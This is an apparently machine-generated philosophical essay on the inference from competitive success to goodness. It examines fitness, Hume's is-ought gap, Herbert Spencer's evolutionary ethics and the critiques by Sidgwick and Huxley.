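# Social Darwinism and the Inference from Competitive Success to Goodness

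## What the inference from winning to goodness claims

People often treat success in competition as a sign of worth. They say that a firm that outlasted its rivals must have been the better firm, or that a custom that has lasted a thousand years must have some merit. From the 1850s the English philosopher Herbert Spencer built an ethical system around a related idea, that the evolution of life and society tends towards what is good. Charles Darwin's account of evolution, published in 1859, seemed to give that idea a biological basis. Critics attacked the reasoning early and later called its political uses "social Darwinism". In 1903 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued that it rests on a confusion about the word "good". Some writers on technology still argue on similar grounds for speeding up economic and technical growth, and a few would accept AI systems replacing humanity.

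The reasoning fits into three lines:

1. X wins.
2. Whatever wins is good.
3. So X is good.

X can be a species, a firm, a nation or an idea. Most of the dispute is about line 2, but line 1 is more complicated than it looks, and the biology is relevant to line 1.

### Selection and fitness

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that leave more copies in an environment become more common there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* illustrates it with an example of Darwin's. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they raise more pups, and the pups take after their parents. After enough generations, most of the wolves have long legs. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced this to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce in a given environment,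 and offspring resemble their parents in these differences. Without the third condition, the process has no lasting effect. For example, a wolf that is fast only because it ate well as a pup does not pass that speed on to its offspring.

Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a variant in a given environment, relative to its rivals. It is no measure of merit, and both qualifications in the definition matter. Long legs that pay off on an open plain may be a waste of food in a place where the prey hides in burrows. As for rivals, a little arithmetic shows what "relative" means. Suppose type A makes up a share p of a population and type B the rest, and that they leave on average w(A) and w(B) offspring each. In the next generation A's share is

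p′ = p·w(A) / [p·w(A) + (1 − p)·w(B)]

The bottom of the fraction is the mean fitness, the average over everybody. (Organisms with two copies of each gene need a longer formula of the same build.) Start with 50 of each type, and let A leave 3 offspring and B leave 2. The next generation has 150 As and 100 Bs, so A's share has gone from 50% to 60%. Now put the same animals through a terrible decade in which A leaves 0.9 and B leaves 0.6. The next generation has 45 As and 30 Bs, and A's share is again 60%. A has won by exactly as much as before, although the population has shrunk from 100 to 75 and A's own line is dying out. Only the ratio counts. To learn that A is the fitter type is to learn nothing about how well A is doing, let alone whether its success does anybody any good. (Selection can lower mean fitness as well as raise it, which is a subject of its own.)

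Sometimes there is no winner. Suppose that each of two types does better than the other when it is rarer. The rarer type then spreads until the two are equally common, and they stay that way. Which type is "the fitter" depends on which is rarer at the time.

### The charge of tautology

Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and Darwin adopted it a few years later. Critics have objected ever since that the phrase is circular. If the fittest animals are identified by their survival, then "the fittest survive" means "the survivors survive", which is true whatever happens in nature and so explains none of it. Biologists have sometimes defined fitness in ways that invite this objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes C. H. Waddington, who in 1968 equated the fittest individuals with those that are best at passing on their gametes.

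The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty gave the standard answer in 1979, and Robert Brandon had published a similar one the year before. On their view, fitness is a propensity. Just as a glass can be fragile and never break, an organism can have traits that make it likely to leave many offspring in its environment and yet leave none. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before she has children, her sister was no fitter. Fitness therefore means expected reproductive success, and "the fitter leave more offspring" becomes a statement about probabilities that can fail in any given case.

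Defining fitness precisely proved harder. An early definition made x fitter than y if x had a better than even chance of leaving more offspring. But a bird with a large brood may lose every chick to hunger when a smaller brood would have survived. Variation in the number of offspring also matters. In an example of Brandon's, one organism leaves 2 offspring every year, while another leaves 1 and 3 in alternate years. Both average 2, but after ten generations the first has 1,024 descendants and the second has 3 to the fifth power, or 243. (The encyclopedia gives 512 for the first, which is one doubling short.) In 2013, Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed measuring fitness as the growth rate over the very long run, taking into account every line of descent an organism might have, weighted by its probability. By that measure, an organism certain to leave one offspring is fitter than one with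 equal chances of leaving none or two, because the second organism's line eventually dies out.

Not everyone thinks this removes the whole difficulty. The philosopher Elliott Sober allows that "the fitter will probably have more descendants" may be a necessary truth, but holds that it can still help explain things. That seems reasonable. The Darwinian claims that can be tested and could turn out false are ones such as "long legs help these wolves in this place".

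The answer to the tautology charge creates a problem for the argument from winning. If fitness meant actual success, every winner would be the fittest by definition, even one that won by luck, and it is hard to see how calling it the fittest would be praise. If fitness means expected success, the winner may not be the fittest. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists put the fitness of two populations at a ratio of 7 to 3, but the two then leave equal numbers of offspring in one generation. Chance may have intervened, which biologists call drift, or the estimate may have been wrong. Counting offspring in that generation can't show which, so someone has to find out what the traits actually do. Similarly, a firm may outlast its last competitor because it had the better product or because the other firm's warehouse flooded, and its survival alone doesn't show which.

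Winning can also mean different things. The biologist Leigh Van Valen wanted to measure fitness by how much energy a lineage or community controls, and the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard by how likely a lineage is to persist. For most animals with distinct generations, these measures roughly agree with counting offspring. They may disagree for a clonal plant or a termite colony living with its fungus, in which case X can win by one measure and lose by another.

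### The bridge premise and Hume's gap

Still, line 1 is a factual claim that people can check with enough work, while line 3 is a value judgement. Getting from "this wins" to "this is good" requires line 2, the bridge premise, which is itself a value claim. It is easy to miss because speakers usually leave it out. For example, "They put every other grocer in town out of business, so they must be the best" goes from a fact about grocers to a value judgement without stating the premise that connects them.

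The Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed this kind of jump in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that writers on morality start with statements about what is, then switch without warning to what ought to be. It seemed "altogether inconceivable" to him that the second could be deduced from the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading of this remark is that, as a rule of logic, no conclusion about values follows validly from purely factual premises. R. M. Hare called the rule "Hume's Law", and it is also known as the is–ought gap.

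Scholars disagree about whether Hume meant anything so sweeping. Some read him as ruling out only strict demonstration, so that facts might still make a moral conclusion probable. Others read him as saying that people need feelings of approval and disapproval to get the idea of virtue, but can then judge a trait by reasoning from facts about its effects. Both readings allow quite a lot of moral argument from facts, but neither supports an inference from the result of a competition alone, because something other than the result still has to supply the approval.

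Logicians have tried to find counterexamples to the rule that no "ought" follows from an "is". The best-known, given by the New Zealander A. N. Prior in 1960, starts from the fact that tea-drinking is common in England. By ordinary logic it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which seems to derive an "ought" from an "is". Charles Pigden replies in *Barriers to Entailment*, his review of a book by the logician Gillian Russell in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that what follows the "ought" makes no difference to the validity, since the inference is just as valid with "pampered" in place of "shot". An argument from winning to goodness cannot rely on an "ought" like this, because it has to support the verdict that the winner is good and not the verdict that the winner is bad.

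Russell (2022), in *How to prove Hume's Law*, later proved a precise version of the rule as one case of a theorem about several such barriers. Vranas (2010), however, maintains in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"* that Hume's Law is strictly false, because "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". That entailment holds in the usual logics of obligation, where whatever could not be otherwise also holds in every ideal state of affairs. But a grocer's victory is not necessary in that sense, and an obligation of this kind can't guide anyone's choices because nobody could breach it.

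Evolution may well explain why people have moral feelings, which adds to the temptation to draw moral standards from it. *Evolution and Ethics*, a textbook chapter (Fieser, 2001), distinguishes the question of where morality comes from from that of which standards people should follow. Darwin's answer to the first was that tribes whose members were brave, loyal and ready to help one another would beat other tribes, so those dispositions would spread. If he was right, this explains why people feel they ought to help a neighbour, but it doesn't settle whether they ought to.

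Evolution can also explain feelings nobody wants to encourage. Fieser points to research in which infants of 14 months help an adult reach for something without being asked, and also hoard things for themselves. If selection produced both tendencies, the fact that they evolved cannot be the reason for praising one and curbing the other. In the 1890s, the biologist T. H. Huxley made much the same point about philanthropists and thieves. Similarly, evolution presumably has something to do with people's ability to count, but nobody checks a sum by asking whether ancestors who believed the answer had more children.

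### Four forms of the bridge premise

People defend at least four forms of the claim that whatever wins is good, though few would put it in exactly those words. They seldom say which form they mean, and some retreat from a bold form to a modest one when challenged, then return to the bold one afterwards. Readers can tell which form is in use by asking what would show the claim to be false.

One way to deal with Hume's gap is to deny that it exists. Francis Snare observed that the logical reading of Hume assumes that no factual statement is already a value judgement. Someone who holds the identity claim rejects this assumption. On their view, being good is the same thing as being fitter or more evolved, so showing that something is fitter also shows that it is good. For example, a shopper might call the surviving supermarket the better shop and, when asked in what way, reply that it is still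 here. A single case of something fitter that isn't better, or better that isn't fitter, would refute the claim. If the supermarket won by paying someone to burn down the competition, the shopper might answer that only fair victories count. But then he is using fairness as a separate standard, and goodness is no longer the same thing as winning. Moore later raised a more general objection, that one can always sensibly ask whether the fitter thing is good.

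The indicator claim is more modest, and probably closer to what most people have in mind. It holds that winning is evidence of goodness, because competition rewards traits that are good on other grounds. A restaurant that has been open for years is a decent bet, since diners tend not to go back to bad ones. This doesn't violate Hume's rule against deriving an "ought" from an "is", because the claim assumes a standard (good food at a fair price) from the start. One terrible old restaurant doesn't refute it either, because it only claims a correlation. Suppose 100 new restaurants open, 50 good and 50 bad. If 60% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones last five years, the survivors are 30 good and 10 bad, so a survivor is good three times out of four. Now suppose they all open instead in a square full of tourists who will never return, where good ingredients only add to the costs. If 20% of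 the good ones and 40% of the bad ones last, the survivors are 10 good and 20 bad, and survival is evidence of a bad restaurant. Whether success indicates goodness therefore depends on the environment, as fitness does. People have to taste the food to find out which kind of environment they are in, so the indicator claim can't settle what good food is.

Suppose instead that a city lets any bus company run any route at any fare. A defender of this policy may admit that the winning company is dreadful. She is making the process claim, that open competition tends to give better results than deliberate steering, whatever one thinks of a particular winner. To refute her, a critic needs a timetable that real officials could draw up and run, with shorter waits or lower fares. Because she claims only a tendency, he needs examples from more than one city. His best examples are of negative-sum competition,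 which leaves every participant worse off than under an available alternative. Two companies might race each other to the same stops at rush hour, burning more fuel without carrying more passengers, when a simple rule about departure times would have saved both of them money. She can fairly reply by narrowing her claim to competition under sensible rules, but somebody has to write those rules, so the two are then arguing about how much steering there should be.

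The inevitability claim differs from the others because people who make it need not think the winner is good. They hold that resisting the likely winner is pointless, so one should side with it. A town councillor might say, for example, that a supermarket is coming whatever anyone does, so the council had better support it. The forecast may be wrong, and such forecasts can come true partly because people hear them and give up. But even if nothing the council could do would keep the supermarket out, it follows only that the council has no duty to keep it out, not that it should help. Similarly, a doctor's certainty that a patient will die by spring is not a reason to hasten the death. A forecast is not a moral reason by itself, but it can change what is worth trying. A lost fight costs money, and early support might win a promise to keep the town's pharmacy open. Those are good reasons if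 the money and the pharmacy are worth having, which the councillor would need to argue separately.

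## Herbert Spencer's evolutionary ethics, 1851–1893

Critics of the inference from winning to goodness usually start with Herbert Spencer (1820–1903), a railway engineer and journalist who later wrote a long series of books on biology, psychology, sociology and ethics. Ethics was the purpose of the series. In 1879 he recalled that he had wanted to find a scientific basis for right and wrong since his first essay, in 1842. He is harder to place among the four forms of the bridge premise than his reputation suggests, partly because his tone when writing about the poor differed from his tone when writing about the meaning of "good".

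### Hardship and the poor law, 1851

Spencer's first book, *Social Statics* (1851), came out eight years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*. It starts from the claim that all evil comes from a mismatch between a creature's constitution and its conditions. A shrub sickens without light, and a bachelor is unhappy because he can't afford to marry. Spencer then claims that such mismatches shrink over time. Greyhounds taken to the high Andes, for example, ran out of breath in the chase, but over generations they acquired better lungs. If human character adapts in the same way, people will slowly come to suit life in society and evil will fade away.

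Spencer used the theory against England's Poor Law, which obliged parishes to support the destitute out of a local tax. He first objected that a government may only protect its citizens, so it does wrong when it taxes one of them to relieve another. This objection did not rely on evolution. He then added two arguments from adaptation, which he considered independent of that principle. He did not clearly separate the two arguments in his text.

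Spencer argued that predators, by killing the old and sickly members of a herd, spare those animals a slow death and leave the herd better suited to its surroundings. He saw the same "stern discipline" in human poverty. He granted that it seems hard for a sick labourer to go short, or for widows and orphans to struggle for their lives, but he thought that for humanity as a whole these fates were "full of the highest beneficence". Poor relief, he argued, lets the reckless raise families they could not otherwise feed, and makes it harder for the careful people whose taxes fund it to afford families of their own.

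Spencer's other argument is that hardship moulds people for life in society. Social life requires habits that people have to acquire, above all the ability to give up a small pleasure now for a larger one later. Spencer thought that people learn this habit through want and that their children inherit the gain. Relief, he argued, removes the pressure, so the habit weakens and later generations have to acquire it again with the same pain. He applied this reasoning to givers as well, arguing that sympathy grows with exercise and that paying taxes for relief does not exercise it.

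For that reason he didn't oppose all charity. He approved of private help for people ruined by accidents or by other people's dishonesty, and he thought even a spendthrift might be given another chance after a hard lesson. He admitted that such help slows adaptation a little, but he expected the growth of sympathy to make up for it in most cases.

The two arguments depend on different facts. Weeding out improves a population only if the people who fail differ by inheritance from those who survive. A bricklayer who falls off a scaffold may not differ in this way, and his orphans may not either. Moulding requires no deaths, but it works only if hardship teaches thrift more often than it ruins people's health, and if children inherit the habit. Spencer defended the whole doctrine by comparing soft-hearted reformers to a surgeon who lets his patient die because he can't bear to hurt him. The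 comparison suits moulding, where the person who suffers also gains, but not weeding out, where the widow suffers and other people's descendants gain.

Spencer also argued against poor relief on economic grounds. He reasoned that the country has a fixed stock of food and the better-off will eat their usual share, so relief only changes who goes short. He added that it reduces later food supplies, because some of the tax would otherwise have paid men to drain land or build machines. This argument does not depend on a theory of evolution, and its weak point is the assumption that the food stock is fixed. By Spencer's own account, some of the tax would have been spent on luxuries. If a householder buys less lace and a pauper buys more bread, some of the labour that made lace can in time go into growing wheat.

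In 1851 Spencer was already judging the results by happiness, and he praised the weeding of the herd because it left a constitution "most productive of happiness". His confidence that hardship leads to happiness was partly religious, since he described the moral law as a divine arrangement that people were foolish to second-guess. He also appealed to history, writing that slave-owning countries were poorer than their neighbours and that the East India Company, after all its conquests and monopolies, was £50 million in debt. These were arguments that what is right wins in the long run. They don't show that every winner is in the right, because even if every honest merchant eventually prospered, some prosperous merchants could still be thieves.

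### Fittest and best, 1864–1872

In *The Principles of Biology*, which began to appear in 1864, Spencer took up Darwin's theory and renamed natural selection "survival of the fittest". Readers have associated the phrase with his views on the poor ever since. A textbook extract from *Social Statics* titles the poor-law chapter "Survival of the Fittest Applied to Humankind", although the book appeared in 1851, thirteen years before he coined the phrase.

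Spencer denied that survival of the fittest meant survival of the best. In April 1872 the Unitarian philosopher James Martineau described the theory as "survivorship of the better" and used that description to argue for a divine mind. Spencer replied in *Mr. Martineau on Evolution*, published that June, that these were Martineau's words and not his. He wrote that the law is the survival of those "constitutionally fittest to thrive under the conditions in which they are placed", not of the "better" or the "stronger" in anything like the ordinary meanings of those words. Very often, he added, what people would call inferiority is the cause of the survival.

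Spencer's explanation was that size, strength and intelligence reduce fertility. A species that can live without them does better to lose them and breed faster, and he thought this was why so many parasites are degraded forms of higher types. He claimed that parasitic species outnumbered all other animal species combined, so he thought such cases were in the majority. He said that because "survival of the fittest" was his phrase, he was competent to explain that he chose "fittest" to cover them. He also called parasites inferior to the animals they torment, which required some measure other than survival, and he set out that measure seven years later.

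### From conduct to goodness, 1879

By the time he published *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer no longer appealed to the Creator in his argument. He explains in the preface that moral rules are losing the authority they had when people thought them sacred, and that society needs a scientific code to replace them. His own code starts with the behaviour of microscopic animals.

Spencer defines conduct as acts adjusted to ends. Lighting a fire is conduct, but an epileptic's convulsions are not, because they have no purpose. Most conduct has no moral side, but it shades by degrees into conduct that has one. A walker may go to a waterfall over the moor or through the wood as he likes, but the choice becomes a moral one if his companion is too weak for the longer way over the moor. Since there is no sharp line between the two kinds of conduct, he thinks that anyone who wants to understand moral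 conduct has to begin with conduct in general, including that of animals.

Among animals he finds that the fit between acts and ends improves from the lower types to the higher. The simplest creatures in pond water swim about at random until they bump into food or into something that eats them. A cuttlefish chases fish and hides behind its ink. An elephant can find food from far off and uses a branch to keep away flies. Better adjustment lengthens life, but length is not enough as a measure, since an oyster may outlive a cuttlefish while doing almost nothing. Spencer therefore adds breadth, meaning how much activity goes on at a time, and he multiplies:

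amount of life = length × breadth

Spencer gives no unit for breadth of life, and nobody has measured it, but his ranking depends on it. Suppose an oyster lives ten years at one unit of activity, for a total of 10, and a cuttlefish lives two years. The cuttlefish has more life than the oyster if its activity is eight units, for a total of 16, but less if its activity is four, for a total of 8.

Being more evolved in this sense is different from being fitter. A cod, Spencer says, spawns a million eggs so that two may reach breeding age. A pair of elephants that raises two calves to breeding age has replaced itself just as well, so fitness gives no reason to rank one species above the other. Spencer nevertheless ranks the elephant far above the cod because its life is longer and fuller. He ranks human beings in the same way, placing what he calls the higher races above the lower because they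 have better food, clothes and houses. The textbook extract associates Spencer with claims of European racial superiority, and passages like this one support it by presenting a comparison of what people own as a ranking of races.

Spencer also ranks conduct by how it affects others. Fish scatter their eggs and leave them, birds feed their young, and human parents spend years teaching theirs. A hawk, however, can feed its brood only by killing small birds. Spencer considers such conduct imperfectly evolved, because total life would be greater if each creature could reach its ends without stopping others from reaching theirs. He argues that people can achieve this only in permanently peaceful societies, and that conduct is more evolved still when citizens help one another. He calls societies organised for war "militant" and those that live by trade and free contract "industrial", and he holds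 that conduct becomes more moral as the industrial kind takes over.

If total life is the measure, peaceful cooperation ranks highest, but it doesn't follow that anything pushes creatures towards it. Hawks, for example, still prey on small birds. Spencer did propose a mechanism for human societies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* traces through his sociology. He argued that war forces small groups to combine into larger ones, within which trade grows, and that societies that protect life, liberty and property then prosper and gradually replace those that don't. By the end of his life he was much less confident that industrial societies would avoid war.

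Spencer asks what "good" means only after he has ranked conduct as more or less evolved by how well it serves the lives of oneself, one's children and one's fellows. He argues that people call things good or bad according to how well they serve their ends. A good knife cuts, a bad umbrella lets in the rain, and a good jump gets the jumper across. People likewise call conduct good when it serves the same three ends he used in his ranking. He concludes that the conduct people call good is "the relatively more evolved conduct".

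If Spencer had stopped there, he would have been close to the identity claim. But he goes on to say that this judgement makes "an assumption of extreme significance", namely that life is worth living, so someone who thinks life is a misfortune ought to blame conduct that prolongs it. He then finds that optimists and pessimists both judge life by whether it brings more agreeable feeling than disagreeable. He concludes that conduct is good or bad according to the total pleasure and pain it causes for everyone, immediately and in the long run.

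As evidence, Spencer imagines familiar acts and traits with their effects reversed. He thinks nobody would condemn assault if gashes felt pleasant and made people stronger, or praise nursing if it always made the sick worse. In his view, nobody could go on calling courage a virtue if it necessarily made both the brave man and his country miserable. These cases show that pleasure and pain matter a great deal to moral judgement, but not that nothing else does. A man gashed against his will might still have a complaint, even if the gash felt pleasant.

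With the missing premise in place, the argument is:

1. The more evolved conduct is, the more life it produces, in the agent, the agent's offspring and other people.
2. Life brings more pleasure than pain.
3. Whatever brings a surplus of pleasure is good.
4. So more evolved conduct is good.

Line 3 is the bridge premise, and it doesn't mention evolution. Line 2 is a factual claim that might be false, and by Spencer's own reasoning, if it were false, more evolved conduct would be worse. He asks at this point, "Has evolution been a mistake?", which would make no sense if "good" simply meant "more evolved".

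Spencer doesn't prove line 2 in these chapters, though he offers some support later in the book. He argues that animals that enjoyed what harmed them would have died out, so in the survivors pleasure must generally go with useful acts and pain with harmful ones. This is a good argument about which acts will be pleasant, but it leaves open whether an animal has more pleasure than pain over its life. Pain keeps animals alive too, and a species that lived in constant fear of predators could fit this pattern.

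### Inherited habits

In 1872 Spencer held that the inferior often survive, and in 1879 that human conduct was progressing towards peace and mutual help. He could believe both because he thought that parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives, a doctrine often called Lamarckism after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. The encyclopedia's *Herbert Spencer* describes how he applied it to morals. People come to associate certain kinds of act with pleasure and to approve of them. Their children inherit a little of that approval, exercise it and pass on more. Over many generations the feeling becomes a moral intuition, and people feel that an act is right without working out its effects. This process does not require the less fit to die out. By 1886 Spencer was arguing that as human mental and moral capacities develop, natural selection matters less and inherited habit matters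 more.

Biologists were moving away from the idea that acquired traits are inherited. The German biologist August Weismann held that the reproductive cells are separate from the rest of the body, so changes to the body during life can't reach the offspring. Spencer argued against him in *The Inadequacy of "Natural Selection"* (1893), using evidence about the sense of touch. The physiologist Ernst Weber had found that a person can feel two compass points as separate only if they are at least a twelfth of an inch apart on the tip of the forefinger, two and a half inches on the middle of the back, and a twenty-fourth of an inch on the tip of the tongue. Spencer asked how such a sensitive tongue could have helped anyone survive. He argued that a tongue as precise as a fingertip could detect a fish bone, and that people with serious speech defects still earn a living. But the tongue is always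 exploring the teeth, so he thought the inherited effects of practice would explain its sensitivity. In his own experiments, two blind boys could tell points apart at a fourteenth of an inch, and two skilled typesetters at a seventeenth.

The typesetters' sharper touch is evidence that practice improves touch, but not that their children inherit the improvement. Everyone's tongue explores their teeth from childhood on, so each person might acquire its sensitivity afresh rather than inherit it. Spencer also relied on a mare that was said to have borne foals with zebra-like markings long after mating with a quagga, a relative of the zebra. He took this as proof that the body can alter the reproductive cells, but biologists later gave up the belief that an earlier mate can affect a female's later young. His conclusion that in complex animals the inheritance of acquired traits was "an important,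 if not the chief, cause of evolution" also proved wrong. Some effects of parents' lives do reach their offspring, but biologists have found nothing like the steady accumulation of habits that his theory required.

Without the inheritance of acquired characteristics, Spencer's argument that poor relief interferes with the moulding of character by hardship loses its force. Hunger may teach a man to save, but his son doesn't inherit the lesson, so relief can't undo an inherited gain. Spencer could still appeal to the weeding out of the unfit, though by his own account this often favours the inferior. He could also argue that a state may only protect its citizens, or that generous relief discourages work, but neither argument needs evolution. A defender could rightly say that parents teach thrift and sympathy even if they don't transmit them biologically. But a single generation can drop what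 it was taught, and people teach their children cruelty and prejudice in the same way, so culture can carry moral progress forward without making it likely.

### Darwin and the care of the weak

This mistake about heredity doesn't explain the difference between Spencer and Darwin, because Darwin also believed that acquired traits are inherited, as Spencer pointed out in 1893. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) Darwin put the weeding argument almost as bluntly as Spencer had. He wrote that civilised people build asylums, pass poor laws and vaccinate, which lets the weak have children, and that anyone who had bred animals would know this was harmful to the human race.

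But Darwin didn't conclude that people should stop helping the weak. He traced the urge to help to the instinct of sympathy, which evolved as one of the social instincts and then spread more widely. He thought people could not suppress it without damaging the noblest part of their nature. He too used the example of a surgeon, but to make the opposite point. A surgeon may harden himself because he is acting for his patient's good, but deliberately neglecting the weak would do a great and certain evil now for a benefit that might never come. So people must put up with the bad effects of helping, he wrote, although he hoped that the weak would marry less often.

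Darwin was no egalitarian, and the same book ends by recommending open competition so that the ablest can raise the most children. Still, he wanted to keep the instinct of sympathy because he thought it noble, even though he believed it was hindering selection. Spencer prized sympathy just as highly, but the two men disagreed about the facts. Darwin listed poor laws among the things people do out of sympathy, while Spencer thought that such laws left people no occasion to exercise it. Spencer was also surer than Darwin of the later benefit. He treated it as a law of life, and so he was willing to let people suffer for it.

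### Which claim Spencer made

The identity claim does not describe Spencer's view well, though Moore later attributed it to him. Spencer denied in 1872 that the fittest are the best, and according to *Herbert Spencer* he repeated the denial when T. H. Huxley accused him of confusing the two. Some of his sentences do sound like the identity claim when read alone. He warned in his preface that some of his conclusions, which he had drawn separately, become untrue when readers take one without the other.

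In ethics, Spencer held a form of the indicator claim in which the sign of goodness was highly evolved conduct, which he thought good because it brings happiness. He couldn't use survival as the sign, because parasites survive. In politics, he held the process claim, that adaptation under equal freedom gives better results than relief organised by the state, whatever happens to a particular widow. He also came close to the inevitability claim in 1851, when he wrote that no law could reduce the suffering of the transition by "one jot". But he used this to argue that relief was useless, and never as a reason to side with the strong.

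The encyclopedia's *Herbert Spencer* opens by saying that Spencer is "typically, though quite wrongly, considered a coarse social Darwinist". That judgment is right about his theory of goodness. In a letter to John Stuart Mill, around 1863, he protested that Mill had made him look like an opponent of utilitarianism, the view that right conduct is whatever promotes happiness, and said he accepted happiness as the ultimate end. In 1907 the scholar A. G. Sinclair called him an evolutionary hedonist rather than an ethical evolutionist. Spencer also opposed slavery and thought war a mark of undeveloped conduct, unlike those who later praised the struggle between nations.

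The entry is too lenient on Spencer's treatment of the poor. It traces most of the "nasty" rhetoric to *The Man Versus the State* (1884), a set of magazine articles against creeping socialism, and treats it as polemic. But the passage about widows and orphans comes from his first book, a systematic treatise he published at 30. He reprinted it in one of the 1884 articles, saying that a third of a century had given him no reason to retreat from it and that the survival of the fittest did even more good than he had thought. This also counts against *Will the Real Herbert Spencer Please Stand Up?*, an essay in his defence which maintains that he never called it good that the fit survive. His definition of "fit" was neutral, but he did call their survival good when he wrote about the poor.

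In 1851 Spencer wanted land to be common property and everyone to have the vote, but he later gave up both policies because he came to believe they would do harm. He never gave up his opposition to the poor laws, although the argument that hardship improves people over the generations depended on a theory of heredity that was already losing ground by 1893.

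## The first critics of evolutionary ethics, 1876–1902

Three years before Spencer published *The Data of Ethics*, the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1876) asked in *The Theory of Evolution in Its Application to Practice* what anyone could learn about right conduct from evolution. He accepted evolution as an account of the past. But he suspected that people used the word "evolution" in several senses and treated the support for the best-supported sense as support for the others, so he examined each sense separately.

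In its widest sense, evolution means only that living things arose by small changes from earlier living things, without separate acts of creation. It follows that conscience has a history, and some people thought this settled ethical questions. Sidgwick replied that every moral principle anyone has held must have developed from something earlier, including principles that contradict one another, so the fact that a principle developed can't show that it is true. It also can't discredit all moral principles, because human reasoning developed too, and anyone who distrusts whatever has developed must also distrust the reasoning that led to this conclusion.

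Most people who speak of evolution also mean progress, and Sidgwick's main objection concerns this sense of the word. A naturalist may show that some quality has increased as life evolved, but evidence of this change doesn't show that the quality is worth having. Sidgwick thought the French philosopher Auguste Comte had missed this. Comte told statesmen to help mankind along the path its history was already taking, but gave no clear reason why they should promote that path.

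The objection gets harder to answer when someone names the quality that is supposed to increase, such as complexity of organisation. Sidgwick doubted that anyone would value complexity for its own sake. People value it because they expect it to bring happiness, so happiness is the standard and evolution is at most a guide to it. He doubted that it was a good guide, because a society becomes more complex as its jobs become more specialised, and a worker who repeats one operation all day has a narrower life than before. The experts also disagreed about where progress was heading. Comte expected governments to regulate more and more, while Spencer expected them to do little beyond keeping the peace and enforcing contracts.

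Darwin had proposed a different standard in *The Descent of Man*. He defined the general good as rearing the greatest number of individuals in full health and vigour, with all their faculties perfect, under the conditions they live in. Sidgwick noticed that "perfect" already assumes a standard of goodness. Without that clause, he thought, the definition reduces living well to living. Any two equally numerous species would then seem equally good, and a high birth rate would outweigh the finest moral and intellectual gifts. He granted that a society that can't survive has a fault that no other merit makes up for, but it doesn't follow that every improvement to a society helps it survive, just as not every improvement to a house makes it stand longer.

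Spencer partly answered this objection in his 1879 book, where he argued that more evolved conduct is good because it brings happiness. Sidgwick replied in *Mr. Spencer's ethical system* (1880) that explaining how a morality arose doesn't necessarily establish its authority. Spencer could agree about the morality of his own day, which he considered defective, but he wanted to establish the authority of a truer morality that would replace it. But coming later doesn't make a morality truer. Since both men took happiness as the standard, their remaining disagreement was over how much evolution could tell anyone about producing it.

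### Huxley's Romanes Lecture

T. H. Huxley's attack on evolutionary ethics drew more notice because he had defended Darwin in public for more than thirty years. He delivered it on 18 May 1893 as Oxford's annual Romanes Lecture. He had recently had influenza, and Oxford Magazine's *The Romanes Lecture* complained that much of the audience could at times hardly hear him. The printed version reached more people. According to *Jungle versus Garden*, a guide to his papers, the publisher printed 3,000 copies in one month.

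Huxley thought the advocates of an "ethics of evolution" were probably right that moral feelings had evolved. But he pointed out that immoral feelings had evolved too, and that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Evolution may explain how both arose, but it gives no new reason to prefer one to the other. He drew a comparison with the sense of beauty, which someone might one day explain completely without making anything look more or less beautiful. In a letter of March 1894, included in his *Letters and Diary 1894*, he wrote that evolution accounts for morality but that its principle can't serve as an ethical principle.

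If kindness were better than murder because it has spread further, that judgment would depend on a count that might change. Thieves may also be a type that does best when rare, so selection never removes them, but nobody would think better of theft on learning this.

Huxley traced another mistake to the phrase "survival of the fittest". "Fittest" suggests "best", and "best" sounds like moral praise. If the northern hemisphere cooled, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens, microscopic algae and the tiny organisms that turn snow red. If it grew hotter, the valleys around Oxford might suit only the animals of a tropical jungle. In each case the survivors would be the fittest only because the climate had changed. This refutes the identity claim but not the indicator claim, though anyone defending the indicator claim has to show why success should be a better sign of goodness in human society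 than in these cases.

Spencer accepted the example. He had said much the same about parasites in 1872, and he reminded readers of this after the lecture. He had more reason to object to the lecture's conclusion. Huxley argued that people succeed in the struggle for existence by pushing others aside, while morality requires them to restrain themselves and help others. He said morality aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive", so society makes ethical progress by combating the "cosmic process", his name for the natural course of change that includes the struggle. He also attacked the "fanatical individualism" of those who questioned whether a community may make its members contribute to its upkeep, and readers of Spencer on the poor law would have known that he meant Spencer.

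### The garden and the gardener

Many critics thought Huxley had contradicted himself, and he answered with a long introduction, the Prolegomena. It appeared in *Evolution & Ethics and Other Essays* (1894) and starts with the view from his window on the Sussex downs. Gorse and rough grass had held that ground for thousands of years and so had proved themselves the fittest there. A few years earlier somebody had walled off a patch, cleared it and planted a garden. If the gardener stopped work, the weeds would choke his plants, and in a century or two little would remain but the foundations of the wall.

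Huxley compared the downs with a garden. On the downs, hundreds of seedlings compete for a place that can feed one, and plants that don't suit the conditions die. A gardener limits the number of plants and changes the conditions to suit the ones he wants. His plants can still improve because he breeds from those he likes, which is how wild kale became cabbage. Huxley concluded that evolution requires variation and inheritance, but that the struggle for existence is only one way of selecting. A gardener with an idea of what is useful or beautiful can do the selecting himself.

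To consider why society shouldn't breed better people, Huxley imagined a colony under an administrator as far above men as men are above their cattle. This ruler stops the colonists from fighting, feeds them all and builds drains and roads. The population grows until the land can't feed everyone. A ruler who followed a gardener's method would then remove the incurably ill, the weak and the extra infants.

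Huxley gave several reasons why human beings could not selectively breed their own kind. He doubted that even the keenest judge of character, shown a hundred boys and girls under fourteen, could pick out those who would turn out useful. Many of the traits that matter appear only in adult life, after people have had children. The same trait may also succeed in some circumstances and fail in others. Generosity that does a rich man credit can ruin a poor one, and the daring that makes one person a great financier can get another hanged. He also distrusted the breeders, because people who trained themselves to remove the weak would be suppressing their own sympathy, which he thought held society together.

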